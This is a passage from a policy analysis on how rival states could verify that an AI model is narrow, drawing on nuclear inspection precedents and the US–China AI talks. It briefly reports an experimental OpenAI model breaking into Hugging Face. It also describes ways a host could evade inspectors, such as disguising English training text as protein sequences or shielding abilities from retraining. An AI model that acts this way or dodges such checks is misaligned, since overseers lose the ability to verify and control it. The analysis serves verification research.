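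The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, adopted managed access in its Additional Protocol of 1997. The agency had previously concentrated on sites that states declared, and Iraq had come close to building a bomb at undeclared ones. The protocol lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust that may contain traces of nuclear material. Under managed access, a host can protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, but it must still let inspectors establish whether it has undeclared nuclear material or activities.

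Military sites have been harder to inspect. In 2015, under a separate arrangement, Iranian staff took samples at the Parchin military site while the IAEA monitored them. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to establish that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency said Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Having Iranian staff take the samples protected the site, but the samples couldn't reveal any evidence Iran had already removed. Inspectors who watch a host fine-tune its own model would face a similar problem if the host had altered the model beforehand.

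### A device that shows only yes or no

The closest parallel to testing a secret model is checking that a container holds a real warhead. The warhead's plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which identify it but also reveal details of the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that measures this radiation, keeps the measurement secret, and shows inspectors only whether the object passes.

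The host puts the closed container in front of the detectors. A computer inside a shielded cabinet compares the readings with thresholds both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. It then turns on a green or a red light and erases the readings. The cabinet has no outside connection, and opening it cuts the power.

The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that the green light is genuine. The two sides can build the device together from simple parts and test it on objects that aren't secret. They can also make several identical copies, pick one at random for the inspection and let the inspectors take others apart. But a device with a hidden switch could pass all these tests and still show a false green light during the real inspection. The host is unlikely to let the inspectors take the device home to look for such a switch once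 it has measured a real warhead. Using a secure enclave to certify AI would require the same two kinds of trust.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning the weapons' designs. Their test checked whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They built prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but neither government put the system into practice.

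Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. It was unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain's treaty obligations forbid it to help such a state acquire them. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead, and the teams used an information barrier they had built together. They later adapted its design to plutonium. The project showed that a state without nuclear weapons could help design the equipment, but the two countries are allies, and the 2009 exercise put no real warhead at risk.

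In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to inspect warheads in which the detectors never record anything secret, so inspectors don't need a computer to hide the measurement. Inspectors compare each warhead with a reference warhead they already trust, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. They fire neutrons through the warhead and count how many reach each detector on the far side.

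Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count:

starting count = agreed total − count expected from the reference warhead

final count = starting count + count from the object tested

Suppose the agreed total for each detector is 1,000 neutrons, and the reference warhead would add 300 at one of them. The host loads that detector with 700. An identical warhead brings the count to 1,000, apart from small random variation. If someone has removed material and 450 neutrons get through, the count is 1,150. When the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

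A host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that bring a fake warhead's total to 1,000. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object. If one set is prepared to suit a fake, it has an even chance of being used on the genuine reference warhead, where it would give a wrong total. Ten independent rounds would leave the host with about a one in 1,000 chance of going undetected. In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the comparison using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

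No treaty has adopted any of these three systems. The nuclear treaties limited missiles, launchers and the number of warheads on them, and inspectors could mostly check those limits without proving that each warhead was real. Treaty inspectors have used simple neutron detectors, and chemical inspectors have used instruments that show only listed substances. The full information barrier for warheads is still experimental.

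### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The two kinds of warhead test correspond to different parts of a narrowness certificate. Comparing a warhead with a reference is like checking that the model in use is the one the testers examined. A cryptographic fingerprint can do this more cheaply and precisely than a neutron beam can compare warheads. Checking for plutonium is more like checking whether a model is narrow, but AI testers have no equivalent of the three agreed measurements. Plutonium always emits neutrons, but a model's hidden ability may produce no sign that testers know how to recognise.

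Leaks are also more damaging for AI models than for warheads. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), points out that no single well-kept secret could have stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. The principles were widely understood, so governments concentrated on controlling uranium and plutonium. An inspector who memorised a warhead's design would still need the material to build one, whereas one who copied a model's weights would have the model itself and could make more copies at will.

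Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed a missile, but not that it has deleted every copy of a model. They can also seal a warhead in a container and later check that nobody has opened it, but a seal or fingerprint on one copy of a model does not stop its owner from retraining another. The gate at Votkinsk was useful because every missile had to leave through it in a large vehicle, whereas a protein model fits on a memory stick that inspectors at a gate would not catch.

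Copying does help testers in one way, because they can fine-tune a copy of a model as aggressively as they like without harming the original. Weapons inspectors cannot take apart a warhead that the host wants to keep, or explode it to see whether it works. Fine-tuning is the most informative test of a model, and copying makes it one of the easiest to repeat, provided that the host allows it and somebody can keep the retrained copy from escaping.

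Panda also doubts that computing power can be regulated like plutonium. The IAEA can define in advance how much nuclear material is significant (for plutonium, 8 kilograms), but data, training methods and design all affect how dangerous a given amount of computing is. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, goes further and argues that arms control was designed to count and cap weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industrial competition. This objection applies more strongly to capping computing power than to inspecting a particular model, which is closer to what chemical inspectors do than to counting missiles.

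### Encouragement and warnings

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds the nuclear record encouraging. The strongest verification system in each of three areas (stopping the spread of weapons, limiting US and Soviet arsenals, and banning tests) had no known major failure. States also accepted surprisingly intrusive measures. Almost all disclosed where their civilian nuclear facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

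Those systems developed in stages. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and the IAEA started with research reactors before it covered whole national programmes. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI early, with room to expand. Governments could begin with narrow scientific models whose weights are already public, since a mistake with those would expose little.

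The record is weaker evidence of how reliably inspectors detect cheating. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against each of the strongest systems, and the systems caught them all. But if inspectors caught three out of three attempts, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, and the count excludes any violations that remain secret. Baker's conclusion is also about chips that record how their owners use them for training, and it depends on engineers first developing private, secure and affordable ways to check those chips. It doesn't cover testing what a finished model can do.

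In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks that a state isn't diverting civilian material to weapons, while arms-control inspectors check whether a rival is keeping an agreement about the weapons themselves. The earlier version of MIRI's treaty, which relies on an international agency, resembles the first kind, and the later version, which relies on American and Chinese inspectors, resembles the second. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. The Trilateral Initiative supports this view, because its engineers got much further than its governments did.

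*Proving the Negative* (2026), by the Canadian computer scientist Mark Daley, considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. It argues that the agreement's technical and political problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying will grow. Better analysis may not help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run in the data can also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing capacity.

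Daley uses the dispute over underground nuclear tests to show how people can exploit doubt. A state could indeed muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of narrowness certificates could use the proofs about undetectable backdoors in the same way. Testers could measure how hard each method of cheating is in practice, but no experiment can settle how much risk a government should accept.

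To slow the spiral, Daley wants inspections to separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and to let the host check what inspectors collected and kept. An information barrier does this for a warhead. Daley thinks nobody has yet proven that it can be done for large-scale AI computing against a hostile state. Daley also warns that if somebody has already copied a forbidden model, finding it is too late to prevent the harm.

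The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This suggests that rivals can start such work before they have a treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to spend two decades on it and proposes short rounds of joint testing, which could begin with unofficial exercises or with each country running the same tests separately.

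## What access rival states could obtain now

Testers in the United States and China already examine each other's AI models without a treaty, using whatever the developers publish or sell. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can study those models closely. The leading American companies keep their weights secret and have made their models harder to use from China. The two governments started talks on AI risks in 2026 but have not announced any agreement to let each other's inspectors examine a model.

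### Testing a rival's model without permission

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the downloaded weights on its own computers and compared the models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model trailed on almost all the benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American agents to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

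CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, and DeepSeek could not see the questions or withdraw from the test. Because CAISI had the weights, it could also have retrained the models as aggressively as it liked, although its main findings concerned the models as released. It could not establish how DeepSeek had made them. Developers who publish weights don't usually release the training data or code, as Hall (2026) notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Downloading a model therefore gives testers white-box access but no training-record access. They also can't tell whether the company runs the same weights for its own customers or keeps a stronger model private.

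Some American findings may now be secret. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. If CAISI used an unpublished test to deny certification to a Chinese model, China could neither repeat the test nor dispute the result.

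Chinese testers have had to use commercial interfaces to test American models, except where the developer has published the weights. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported tests of leading models from both countries and found that none had crossed its "red lines", the levels of risk it considered intolerable. It could not rule out that most models had reached the lower "yellow" level for biological and chemical risks, and said stronger claims would need a deeper assessment.

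Commercial interfaces also come with safety filters that a foreign tester can't switch off. Hall describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. It first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A Chinese tester trying to measure an American model's hacking skills could expect similar refusals.

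Even this access has narrowed. OpenAI began blocking traffic from mainland China to its developer interface in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its restrictions in September 2025 to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, but the episode showed that a government could suddenly cut off foreign testers. Testers who buy access through an intermediary can't be sure which model is answering them.

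The United States can therefore test the elicitation and retraining claims for many Chinese models today, while China can barely test the as-delivered claim for the best American models. This makes a reciprocal deal harder to negotiate, because the United States already has the access China would offer in exchange. China could change that by ordering its companies to stop publishing model weights.

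The imbalance is smaller for scientific models. American developers have published the weights of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, so Chinese testers can retrain those as freely as CAISI can retrain DeepSeek's models. But published weights don't help either country learn about the other's private models, which are the ones a moratorium would most need to cover.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Asia Society says the talks did not continue after the change of US administration, mainly because generalist diplomats and security officials ran them without technical staff or authority over leading models. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

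The current talks grew out of President Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. The leaders endorsed both in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and a separate channel for incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange would take place by November according to the American statement and in November according to the Chinese one.

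Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

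Earlier hotlines between the US and China have been unreliable. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the two sides don't need to trust each other before setting up an alert system, because they only have to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. An alert system is therefore easier to agree on than inspections. It is less useful to a certifier because each state reports on its own models, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

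In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could do this by comparing test questions and methods without accessing each other's models. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar-sounding approach, "AI safety in parallel", modest and pragmatic. Exchanging methods would help inspectors later, because two states that had agreed on how to fine-tune a protein model for testing would have less to dispute if one of them judged that the model had failed.

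The Chinese agenda was also modest. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to place AI within broader exchanges that gave China and other countries a full voice. It did not propose access to models, but it called for consequences for failing to report an incident, which goes further than anything in the official statements.

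It is unclear whether the November round took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue first meet?") reported that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred questions about the date to other departments. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the round as due that month.

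The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but not what these were. It also reported that they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Governments that haven't settled what they mean by superintelligence are far from defining a narrow model.

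The United States and China lack reciprocal access partly because neither has an obvious agency to inspect the other's models. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. CAISI, the American body, has the most experience of testing leading models, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. The White House forced out CAISI's new director in April 2026, after four days in the job. China has several ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

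### Disagreements over how rivals could check each other

Researchers from the US and China have started working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The tools for confidential testing fit these categories fairly well. Inspection rooms and supervised interfaces depend on human oversight, zero-knowledge audits on mathematical proof, and recomputation on equipment in the data centre. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and companies.

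They also want agreements to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. "After training on these texts with 10²² FLOP, this model scores below 30% on these questions" would be much easier to check than "This model is narrow", though states could argue for years over the texts and the 30% threshold.

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a "mutually verified data center" that both sides had checked and that could run computations without exposing private data. They base these conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, training methods improve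 quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI, and a treaty might cover even their most sensitive uses.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about showing that a computer followed certain rules. A narrowness certificate also depends on what the resulting model could do or learn, which even a perfect record of the computation would only partly show. Their mutually verified data centre would still be very useful to a certifier, who could run a fine-tuning test there without either state having to trust the other's machines.

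Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2025, also expect that states will eventually be able to verify agreements. They propose six largely independent approaches, three based on hardware and three on people, including protection for whistleblowers. Combining them would make cheating harder, because a host that could tamper with its chips would still have to keep its engineers quiet. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. But a whistleblower could reveal that a supposed protein model began as a chatbot, even if every technical test missed it.

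Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies heavily on inspectors and on counting chips. States could begin these measures without waiting for the hardware, but they would expose more to the inspectors. Scher is one of the Oxford report's many contributors, and the two positions are compatible because inspectors could do the work until private computation was ready.

In China, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University favours independent tests and cryptographic evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Lawfare has published a similar argument for using private computation to check a treaty between the United States and China. Both are right about the principle, but the proofs are still far too slow for fine-tuning a large model, so for now a certifier who insisted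 on them would have to give up the most informative test.

In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the most advanced automated AI development. That request does not commit any company to opening its own models to Chinese inspectors.

Neither country seems likely to do so soon. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to hold China back ("throttling") to encourage a mutual deal. An exemption for narrow models could make a deal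 slightly more attractive to China, because it would leave medicine and industry open to competition. But inspectors who could look inside those models might help the other side compete in those fields.

### A protein-design model from state A

Suppose state A wants a protein-design model certified as narrow, and the inspectors come from its main rival, state B. The model has 100 billion weights and was trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This size is realistic because the largest ESM3 model, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, had 98 billion weights and took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

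B's inspectors would want to know whether someone could make the model general with less than 10²² FLOP, the point at which MIRI's treaty requires notice. That is enough compute to train a model this large on about 17 billion tokens of English. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, the training would need 1.6 terabytes of memory, which would fit on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier version of the treaty, it would take about a week and cost roughly $10,000. Training an untrained network of the same size for comparison would take another week. So the basic retraining test is affordable, and the main problem is getting A to allow it.

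**A publishes the weights.** B can then test the model on its own computers, with its own data and for as long as it likes. A learns nothing about B's methods and cannot fake the results. B could detect a general model hidden behind a filter, and most abilities that fine-tuning can restore. But it could miss an ability that A had deliberately protected against retraining, and it could not verify how A had trained the model or whether A was using the same weights itself.

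A could never take the model back from B or from anyone else who obtained it. The company that developed it would object. So would A's biosecurity officials, because inexpensive fine-tuning can restore knowledge of viral proteins that a developer left out. A might publish a smaller version instead, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3-open in 2024. Testing the smaller model would tell B little about the larger one, even if the company had trained both on the same data.

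**B tests the model through a supervised interface at a neutral site.** A sends the encrypted weights to a data centre in a third country, where B's inspectors can fine-tune the model but cannot copy it. If A capped the data leaving the site at 100 megabytes, B could take at most 0.05% of the weights. B would get almost the same evidence from fine-tuning as from published weights, but would have less time and need to trust the equipment. To confirm that the tested model is the one in use, the two sides would also have to compare fingerprints at A's own data centres.

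A's security service would probably object to the weights leaving the country. China, whichever side it is, might object to the chips, because a secure enclave depends on its manufacturer, which would probably be American. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Washington might object too. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the United States tightened its restrictions in November on the chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. Chinese inspectors who trained a model at a neutral site might need an exemption, although China can already buy H200 chips under licence.

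All the pieces of a neutral site exist in some form, but nobody has put them together. The 2026 enclave trials used a single chip, and a model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes, which is too large for one H200 even before counting the memory needed for training. Until engineers can link enclaves, the site would need guards, sealed machines and supervised deletion of the retrained copies.

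**B's inspectors visit A's laboratory and see the training records under supervision.** Of the three arrangements, only this one would let them check whether A had started from a general model. If A had committed to its starting weights and data in advance, the inspectors could repeat a random sample of the training. Repeating 29 of 1,000 segments would give them a good chance of catching a change that affects a tenth of the run. This would take about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, or three weeks on 16 chips. They could also fine-tune a copy of the model there.

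Inspectors would also want to scan the training data for general text. Proteins are normally written in an alphabet of 20 letters, so ordinary English would stand out. But a host could disguise English as protein sequences by encoding it in those letters. Inspectors could compare the sequences with public databases, which would clear much of a typical collection. The sequences they couldn't match would be the ones A had measured privately, and those may be the most valuable data A has. Drug companies that had supplied them in confidence would have good reason to object.

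State A would also expose its training methods to inspectors who could remember them, and its security service would treat every inspector as a possible spy. The nearest precedent is METR's review at Anthropic, but METR is an American non-profit that Anthropic chose to admit.

| | Published weights | Interface at a neutral site | On-site testing with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B could catch | General abilities that prompts or fine-tuning bring out | The same, within the agreed time and budget | Also a general starting model or undeclared data, if A committed to its records in advance |
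| What B could miss | How A trained the model; whether A uses the same one | How A trained the model; tampering with the site | Small amounts of disguised data; models trained elsewhere |
| What A would lose | The whole model, to everyone | Knowledge of what the model can do and learn | Training methods and perhaps private data |
| Who would object | The company and biosecurity officials | Security services and export-control officials | The company, its data suppliers and security services |
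| What exists today | Published scientific models, usually without full records | Separate components, none tested between rivals | Voluntary reviews within one country |

Unlike a neutral certifier, inspectors from a rival state also have an incentive to refuse the certificate, because A would then lose a valuable model and perhaps several years of work. Even testers with no such motive have wrongly suspected honest models, so B could easily find an excuse to refuse. A would want the two sides to agree on the texts, the training budget and the passing score before B got access to the model. It would also want its own scientists to be able to repeat any test the model failed. B would probably accept such rules if it expected to apply for certificates of its own.

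### A military model

Now suppose A's model recognises submarines from sound recordings. A would never publish its weights, because B could search them for ways to hide its own submarines. At a neutral site, A could block sound recordings and let B test the model only on other tasks, such as learning English, but B might reasonably suspect that A was using the block to hide a general model. On-site inspectors would have to scan recordings that reveal where A keeps its underwater microphones. A's navy would object to all three arrangements, and B would have little reason to believe the results of any test the navy would accept.

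Harack and colleagues think states could verify agreements to regulate AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of work. They are pessimistic mainly about mobile devices such as weapons. A submarine detector that runs in a data centre might be easier to monitor, but its answers would be just as secret.

Existing tests of AI in classified settings stay within one country. According to Asia Society, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. These tests show that testers can keep classified questions secret while examining a company's model. But in the submarine case, the model is classified and the testers work for the rival.

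The agreement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit avoids this problem because it covers how armies use AI and doesn't require either side to open a model. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Bessent did not say how either side would check the other's compliance. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, which could help after an accident but would not reveal what a model can do.

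Many military models may never need a certificate. Training a detector with 100 million weights on 10 billion short pieces of sound would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's treaty. States could agree that military models must stay below that threshold unless their owners accept inspection. This would exempt most small detectors from inspection.

### Inspectors from a third country

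An international agency might be easier for A to accept than inspectors from B. The IAEA already carries out inspections in China, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests them as a useful precedent for AI because the agency works alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. The inspections provide technical checks even though the Chinese regulators are not truly independent.

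IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon states are a limited precedent for AI inspections. China, one of the five such states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts safeguards voluntarily and chooses which civilian sites to offer. The United States has a similar arrangement. Neither has agreed to let the IAEA look anywhere for undeclared weapons work. An AI agency on the same terms could certify published protein models and perhaps some commercial ones, but it would see only what the host country offered.

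Testers from a third country could start sooner, because they wouldn't need a new international organisation. Singapore's AI safety institute has already tested a Google model in an enclave. Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience, but China might see it as too close to the United States. The two rivals would have to agree on a country, and that country would need enough skilled staff to test a large model and enough security to resist both rivals' spies.

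Using testers from a third country would help A protect its secrets more than it would help B learn about the model. B would have to accept a pass without seeing the evidence, although it could write some of the tests for the third country to run. B could also check the testers by secretly submitting general models disguised as narrow ones, and A could submit models it knew to be narrow. These trials would measure the testers' detection and false-alarm rates. The two states could start with published models, before either had to share a secret.
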